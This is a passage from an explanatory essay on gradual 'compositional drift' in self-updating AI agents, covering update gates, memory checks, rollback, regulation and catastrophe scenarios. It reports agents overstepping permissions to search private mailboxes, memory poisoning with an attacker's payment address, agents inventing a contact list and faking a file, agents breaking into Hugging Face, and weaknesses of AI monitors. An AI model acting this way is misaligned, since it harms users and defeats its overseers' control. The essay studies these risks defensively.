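| No large improvement available | 0.5 | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement available | 1.5 | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement available | 3 | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

When there was a real improvement, the gate always found it and kept no other changes. It also needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. But the experiments used small models with three to five runs per condition, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did nearly as well.

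The gate is a good step review, but it compares each version only with the one just before it, on a single measure of success. If the tasks measure only how quickly an agent finds a supplier, an update that makes the agent faster and slightly less cautious will pass, and so will later updates that do the same.

The 5% limit also applies to each update separately, so the gate could let through, on average, five out of every 100 useless updates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a gate that divides one error budget among all future updates, giving each new one a smaller share, so that the overall risk stays limited however many updates there are.

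Lonkar's proposal comes closest to an automatic trajectory review. An update has to improve on the current version in at least one main goal, but its protected abilities, such as refusing harmful requests, are compared with those of a fixed reference version. It also has to pass certain checks, such as limits on tool permissions, however much it improves performance. The company tries the update on a small share of the work before adopting it fully.

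The reference version can change, but only after its replacement passes a test against the old one. If *ε* is the loss allowed against the current reference and *ρ* is the loss allowed at each replacement, then

largest total loss = *ε* + *ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + …

Suppose a company allows a new version to be up to 2 points worse than the reference, and allows each replacement reference to be up to 1 point worse than the one before. After four replacements, an accepted version could be up to 6 points worse than the original: 4 from the replacements and 2 from the allowance for new versions. These rules make explicit how much further decline each new reference allows, though they do not stop it. The 6-point limit holds with high probability, and only if the company keeps using the same measure and the same kind of tasks.

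Lonkar also deals with judges that overrate new versions. In a simulation, the judge overrated each update by 0.25 on a measure where harmful updates were actually 0.10 worse. A gate that relied on the judge accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, while a gate that checked the judge against a more reliable procedure accepted no harmful updates.

That protection needs a lot of data. With 5,000 test cases and 5,000 checks of the judge for each measure, the second gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, but with 20,000 of each it accepted them all. Smaller improvements need more data. With two measures, by Lonkar's planning formula, it takes about 16,000 test cases and 62,000 checks to be confident of accepting a first update that beats its requirement by 0.10. By the hundredth update, the shrinking error budget would roughly triple both figures. The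 formula is deliberately cautious, but few companies could afford 62,000 checks by human experts. Nobody has yet reported trying this gate on a real agent.

### Checking what an agent remembers

A gate that runs thousands of tests isn't practical for an agent that writes a memory after every conversation. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks that need less computation, as part of a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), which puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory.

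Before the agent stores something, the software compares it with a set of protected facts and rejects it if they conflict. Before the agent reads a memory, the software checks that the user has permission to see it and that it is not out of date. The agent also keeps a log of its original observations, which it can add to but never edit. The software periodically corrects the working memory against this log. For example, if a user once said they liked mildly spicy food, and repeated summaries have turned this into a love of very spicy food, the software can use the log to restore the original preference.

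Lam and colleagues give a bound on the drift. If each rewrite distorts the memory by at most *ε*, then *T* rewrites can distort it by up to *Tε*. If the software corrects the memory after every *N* rewrites, the distortion stays below about *Nε* plus whatever error the correction leaves. With *ε* = 0.1, the limit after 1,000 rewrites is 100 without corrections. Correcting the memory every 20 rewrites lowers the limit to about 2 plus the leftover error.

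The proof assumes that the correction works, which is the hard part. It also covers only how faithfully the memory reflects the log, and a faithful memory would not have stopped the customer-service agent, which learned from accurate records to give refunds. If the protected facts included "a person must approve refunds after the return period", the software might catch a memory that directly contradicts this rule, but probably not one that merely makes the agent more inclined to give refunds.

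The check for outdated memories could itself cause drift. SSGM lowers a memory's relevance the longer the agent goes without using it. A spending limit that the manager set in January could look stale by August if no order has come close to it. The company would need to exempt such limits from expiry.

Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a conceptual design and have not measured how well it works. They propose running agents with SSGM for more than 100 turns to test whether drift levels off. An uneditable log also creates a legal problem because a person's data cannot be deleted from it on request, as Ding and colleagues note of a similar design.

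*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports measurements. It tries to identify which memory is misleading an agent before the agent acts. In its example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, while a harmless one looks more suspicious, so reading the memories is not enough to identify the one misleading the agent.

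The researchers instead apply the one-at-a-time method to memories. They pause an agent just before an action, have a language model remove any suspected harmful content from one memory, and let the agent continue with and without the change. They record whether the change alters the agent's next action, stops an attack, prevents a rule violation or makes a failed task succeed. They run each comparison three times and use the majority result.

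Doing this during real work would be too slow, so Pan and colleagues use the results to train a smaller model that predicts them. This model uses the task, the agent's history and the retrieved memories to estimate how risky each memory is. The system then rewrites the risky ones before the agent acts.

The table shows results for agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, with each detector set to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless memories. The last column gives the best of the general-purpose models tested.

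| Test set | Memories that cause harm | DriftGuard finds | Claude Opus 5, given examples, finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 40% |

DriftGuard does better on all three, but most of its warnings would be false at this setting. Among 1,000 memories from MPBench, it would flag about 96 harmless ones and 23 of the 41 harmful ones.

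It also targets a different problem from compositional drift. Pan and colleagues use "memory drift" for the effect of a planted or misleading record, and all three test sets involve memory poisoning. Their training method needs a language model to find and remove something harmful in a memory. In compositional drift there may be nothing to remove, because each record is reasonable. And if an agent has stored records of 30 similar refunds, changing any one of them will probably make no difference.

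Without the agent's history, DriftGuard's main accuracy measure on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This suggests that whether a memory is dangerous depends on what the agent is doing when it retrieves it.

### Restoring the whole system

When a check finds serious drift, the safest response is to return to a version the company approved. The snapshot has to contain the prompt, the memory and the weights from the same moment, because any part that isn't restored can bring the new behaviour back. Lonkar also includes tool versions, request-routing settings, and any steps needed to make an old memory work with newer software.

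Few researchers have tested how well changes to an AI system can be undone. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that only 27 included some way of undoing changes. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much information it lost or what resources it required.

Restoring a snapshot can also create new errors, because it doesn't undo what has happened outside the system. Suppose the purchasing agent orders a pallet of gloves on Wednesday, and that evening the clinics restore Tuesday's snapshot. The agent no longer has a record of the order and may buy a second pallet. If the manager withdrew a supplier's approval on Wednesday morning, the restoration also reinstates that approval. Ding and colleagues describe research in which attackers exploit both kinds of error. One defence is to record payments and other irreversible actions outside the snapshot, and have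 the agent check that record after a restoration.

A company should also practise restoring a snapshot before it needs to. It can restore the January snapshot on an isolated copy, run the held-back tasks and compare the results with those from January. A difference larger than chance would explain means the snapshot is missing something, such as a model version that the provider has since replaced.

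### How often to look

Tallam argues that review has to match the deepest part of an agent that changes. If an agent rewrites its memory, reading its self-description file once a quarter is not enough. If its weights change, the company needs saved copies of the weights and outside tests of each new version.

The rule is right about which parts to check, but taken literally it can set the wrong schedule. Suppose an agent updates its memory daily and its developer retrains the model twice a year. The weights are the deepest part that changes, so a company that reviewed the agent only after retraining would miss six months of memory updates. It would do better to review each part as often as it changes, and to test the whole system whenever the weights change.

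Tallam also suggests watching for copies of an agent that diverge from one another. The dental clinics could do this if each ran its own copy of the purchasing agent. If eleven copies asked before buying a pallet and one did not, the clinics would know which copy to inspect. But this comparison would miss the drift if all twelve had drifted the same way.

### Who has to approve the total?

An alarm is of little use if nobody has to act on it. In many companies, one person can approve an edit, but no one is responsible for the combined effect of all the edits. Three existing sets of rules address this in different ways.

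The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. If another company makes the modification, it takes on the provider's duties. Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

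The definition of substantial modification refers to "a change", which leaves unclear whether small changes count together. Suppose a company makes ten edits to a hiring system, none of which affects compliance on its own, but which together make it unfair to older applicants. A regulator could treat either the tenth edit or the whole series as the substantial modification. The provider has a continuing duty to monitor the system and keep it compliant, so it could not defend the result by pointing out that every edit was small. But it might not realise that a new assessment was due.

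In 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get permission for changes to a device before making them. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. In its guidance for AI devices, the agency asks manufacturers to assess each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative impact.

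Small changes are therefore counted together, at least on paper, before any of them takes effect. For changes outside such a plan, the FDA's guidance on software changes tells manufacturers to compare the modified device with the version the agency last cleared, so the comparison also includes every change since then. Under the 2022 law, another manufacturer can cite only the version the FDA cleared or approved, not one later changed under the plan, which closes one route to the kind of chain that produced the ASR XL hip.

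These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can list in advance. No one can list every memory an agent will store, but a plan could limit how those memories change the agent's behaviour.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a trigger for changes that build up. Under version 2.0, the company had to fully assess a model for dangerous capabilities if the model was much more capable than the last one fully assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the improvements' combined effect.

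This did count small changes together, but only to check whether they could produce dangerous capabilities. A model that had become more flattering or less cautious, but no more capable, might have passed the assessment. Version 3.0 replaced this system with regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models. A report on a model's current state reflects all earlier fine-tuning, but Anthropic itself decides whether the accumulated change is acceptable.

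| Rule | Who assesses the change | Do small changes count together? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually the provider | Unclear, though the whole system must stay compliant |
| FDA change control plans | The manufacturer, with the FDA's approval in advance | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 | Anthropic | Yes, after six months, for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Anthropic | Indirectly, through regular reports |

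None of these rules would cover an agent that buys gloves, but the clinics could write their own. For example, the operations team could approve single edits, but the finance director would have to approve the whole agent again after ten edits, after three months, or as soon as a cumulative alarm sounded. Any edit that affected spending would go to the director immediately. The director would need to see what the agent now does, preferably next to what the January version would have done, because she or he could not spot the problem from a list of ten reasonable edits.

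### Blind spots and costs

A baseline gets less useful with age. The January version of the purchasing agent may lack information about a new supplier or a change in the law. If the clinics start buying medicines, test tasks made up of glove and paper orders will also cover less and less of the agent's work. Replacing the tasks solves the second problem, but the new scores are no longer directly comparable with the old ones. Running the old and new tasks on both versions of the agent for a while at least shows how much of a change in the score comes from the new tasks.

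Tests also cover only behaviour that someone thought to test. Before 2025, few people would have measured how often a chatbot mentioned goblins. Tallam adds that once people monitor one part of a system closely, pressure to improve results can shift change to parts they monitor less. A company can catch more of what tests miss by having someone read a random sample of the agent's real work each month, and by tracking outcomes that don't depend on a prepared test. A monthly total of spending without confirmation for each supplier would have been enough for the clinics to catch the glove problem, even if no one had predicted it.

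Strict gates reject some good updates along with bad ones. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered the agent's performance by 18 percentage points, the agent regained only 14 of them on average under the betting gate. A stricter gate, which also corrected for the number of updates tested, sometimes rejected the main improvement. Lam and colleagues describe a similar risk for memory. If a user moves house, software that rejects anything that conflicts with established facts may not store the new address.

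How strict a gate should be depends on how easily someone can undo a mistake. If an agent learns the wrong preference for pens, someone will complain and the agent can correct it, so the gate can let most such changes through. A payment of $4,000 is much harder to reverse. If the payment software enforced a spending limit, the clinics could let the agent learn more freely about everything else.

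## Could it lead to a catastrophe?

Compositional drift could contribute to a catastrophe, but no known case has come close to causing one. In the purchasing example, it cost a chain of clinics $8,000 a month. For drift to do damage on the scale of a financial crash or a war, five conditions would have to hold at the same time.

| Condition | What it means | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift goes unnoticed | Behaviour moves far from the baseline before anyone compares the two | Trajectory review |
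| It has a consistent direction | Updates keep pushing towards harm instead of cancelling out | A correction towards the baseline |
| The system gains reach | It can affect a lot of money, vital services or many people | Limits on permissions |
| Correction becomes hard | People cannot restore an earlier version, or cannot afford to | Saved versions and staff who can take over |
| The harm is large | Serious damage happens before anyone can respond | Safeguards that do not depend on the AI system |

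As with slippery slopes, all five conditions are unlikely to hold if they are independent. If each has a 30% chance of holding (the numbers here are invented), all five hold about 0.24% of the time. But a single cause could make all of them more likely. Suppose a quarter of companies are in such a hurry that each condition has a 90% chance, while at the other companies each has a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but all five conditions now hold at about 15% of companies. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the same pressures affect every condition.

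### Changes in AI systems and changes in society

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock causes a collapse.

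Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too divided to respond together.

The scenario shows how separate problems could make one another worse, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a modest shock could be enough, because simultaneous attacks on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the world would fail to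 recover.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without a sudden shock or any AI system seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of that work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and the winners could use their money to influence politics.

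Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, describes two kinds of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, society gets better at achieving whatever it can measure and neglects what it wants. For instance, police forces might reduce complaints by suppressing them. In the second, training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence.

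| Account | What changes | How it relates to compositional drift |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Society | An AI system that has drifted could cause one of the disruptions |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | Society | It could happen even if no AI system drifts |
| Christiano's first failure | Society | Both can result from pursuing a poor measure of success |
| Christiano's second failure | AI systems | The closest match, though a single training run might be enough |

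Most of this work therefore reveals little about how likely any particular agent is to drift. Every agent in the economy could match its approved baseline while people lost their jobs and political influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not prevent gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen outside the AI systems, for example by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

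The social accounts also depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

### Would drift push towards danger?

Going unnoticed is the easiest condition for drift to meet, since testers have missed gradual changes in both experiments and products. It is much harder to show that drift would consistently move a system towards serious danger.

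Random updates are unlikely to produce an agent with a coherent, dangerous aim. Suppose an agent would become a serious threat only if ten of its traits changed for the worse, such as its tendency to hide its actions, collect passwords or resist correction. If the traits changed independently and each was equally likely to move in either direction, all ten would get worse in about one case in 1,000. If something made each harmful change 80% likely, all ten would occur in about 11% of cases.

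Christiano suggests that training might provide such a push because it keeps behaviour that scores well. A sophisticated system that wanted influence would try to score well, since people give successful systems more to do. At some point, making the system slightly more influence-seeking might raise its score as much as slightly improving its understanding of its intended goal. A reviewer who looked only at the scores could not tell the two updates apart.

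Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason he gives for optimism is that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Even an agent with no long-term aim could cause trouble. Extra information and permissions help with many tasks, so an agent that developers reward for results may learn to seek more access than it needs.

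### How permissions widen

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents overstep their authority when nobody is attacking them. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. In one, a user asks the agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has a contact record with everything it needs, but if it oversteps, it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

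The table shows results for six of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | Finished the task | Overstepped | Finished without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

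The models that finished the most tasks tended to overstep the most, although model size alone does not explain the pattern. For 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one run succeeded within the limits, so overstepping was usually avoidable. But some tasks may have been unfair, because when a person checked 20 tasks, the permitted route looked feasible in only 70% of them.

Making agents plan before they act was not a good solution. It cut Qwen3.6-35B's rate of overstepping from 61% to 8%, but in runs where the model stayed within its limits, its task completion rate fell from 94% to 23%.

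Cao and colleagues call the behaviour "authorisation drift", but it happens within one session and leaves no lasting change. They also deliberately put temptation into every task, so the rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

Overreach could become part of compositional drift if people or agents made it permanent. Suppose an AI sales agent asks to search a manager's mailbox for one urgent deal, and the manager agrees. The extra detail helps win the customer. After several similar requests, an administrator grants permanent access to save time, and the agent adds the search to its routine for writing emails. It now reads the manager's mail before it writes to anyone, which neither the manager nor the administrator meant to allow.

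### When agents drift together

Drift can also spread between agents that share files and messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, calls this shared-understanding drift. Agents adapt to one another's words and habits until their shared understanding of the task no longer matches the facts or what their operator wanted. This can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has.

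Their example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a shared digital environment. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file whose name suggested it contained them. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

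An invented list is an ordinary error, so this is not a clear case of compositional drift. The agents mainly wasted time, but the incident shows that once agents have stored a false belief in several places, it can persist even after humans correct it. Using models from different companies did not prevent the problem.

The harm depends partly on whether systems fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use agents to order medicines, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals run short in a typical week and can borrow from the others. If all the agents depend on the same faulty model update, every hospital may be fine for two years and then run short in the same week. The average number of failures is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous.

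### Automated research and longer chains of updates

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build new ones. This could lead to more updates between human reviews and leave people less time to examine each update. Anthropic, for example, says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It adds that these systems cannot yet design and develop a successor by themselves, and that it is not inevitable that they will.

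In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure is therefore better evidence of rapid growth than of the exact share.

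If a company keeps reviewing its system every six months while automation makes updates ten times as frequent, each review will come after ten times as much drift, assuming the updates push steadily in one direction. The company could prevent this by reviewing after a fixed number of updates, but it would then have to do ten times as many reviews.

People may not have time to review each change carefully. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A team with 80 hours a week for review can spend two hours on each change if there are 40, but only 12 minutes if there are 400.

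Anthropic uses AI for much of its monitoring as well. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today puts the flagging rate at one or two transcripts per 1,000. If both figures describe the same process, people saw only about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel. Staff also supervise the agents' tasks directly.

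Automated reviewers can share the faults of the models they check. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A model that has become slightly too willing to act without asking might not object when another model does the same. The risk grows if the developer updates the reviewer along with the models it reviews, or if a successor picks up a trait from data its predecessor generated.

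On the other hand, AI makes trajectory review easier. A company could use it to compare every new version with the baseline on thousands of tasks, which no human team could do. Whether automation makes drift worse overall will depend on how much of the saved time companies spend on checking, and whether the checks stay independent of the systems they test.

### When correction comes too late

Restoring an old version of an agent is easy if the operator has a complete copy and can do without the current one. Suppose a port replaces its scheduling staff with an agent, and three years later finds that the agent has been reducing safety margins to move ships faster. The original version cannot operate the cranes installed since then, and the former schedulers have other jobs. The port may have to choose between keeping a dangerous agent running and closing for several weeks.

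Competition could make that choice harder. If the port closes or slows down, shipping companies may move their business to a rival that uses a similar agent. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure, and it could affect several of the five conditions at once. It discourages the port from stopping its agent, and it also encourages the port to give the agent more authority and spend less on review.

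Christiano thinks there may be no clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them will be getting richer. He also suggests that if companies fix small failures quickly, there may be no medium-sized failures to warn people before a large one. That is possible but hard to test, because there would also be no medium-sized failures if the systems were safe.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

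The known product cases were mostly mild, and the companies reversed much of the change. This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but it comes from faults that people noticed in products they could replace. It is weaker evidence about drift that nobody has found, or about systems that people cannot easily switch off.

Drift should also become easier to detect once it begins to cause serious damage, because a hospital, regulator or newspaper is much more likely to investigate a death than a slightly careless answer. This protection works best when harm grows gradually in one place, and is weaker when the first serious failure is irreversible or when many people each lose a little. If 10,000 companies each lose $5,000 to agents that have become careless with money, the total is $50 million, but each company may think its own loss is too small to investigate.

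An attack in July 2026 is better evidence against treating drift as the main danger. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that it arose during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding out. The attack was far more serious than an odd habit or a flattering answer, and it did not result from a long series of approved updates to a deployed product.

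Earlier training probably influenced what the agents did, as it does with every model. If that counted as compositional drift, almost any AI failure would qualify and the term would no longer be useful. One incident cannot show which kind of failure is more common, but it weakens Tallam's claim that gradual drift is the main kind to expect. A company could compare every version of its agent with the baseline and still suffer an attack like this, unless it also limited what the agent could reach during a single task.
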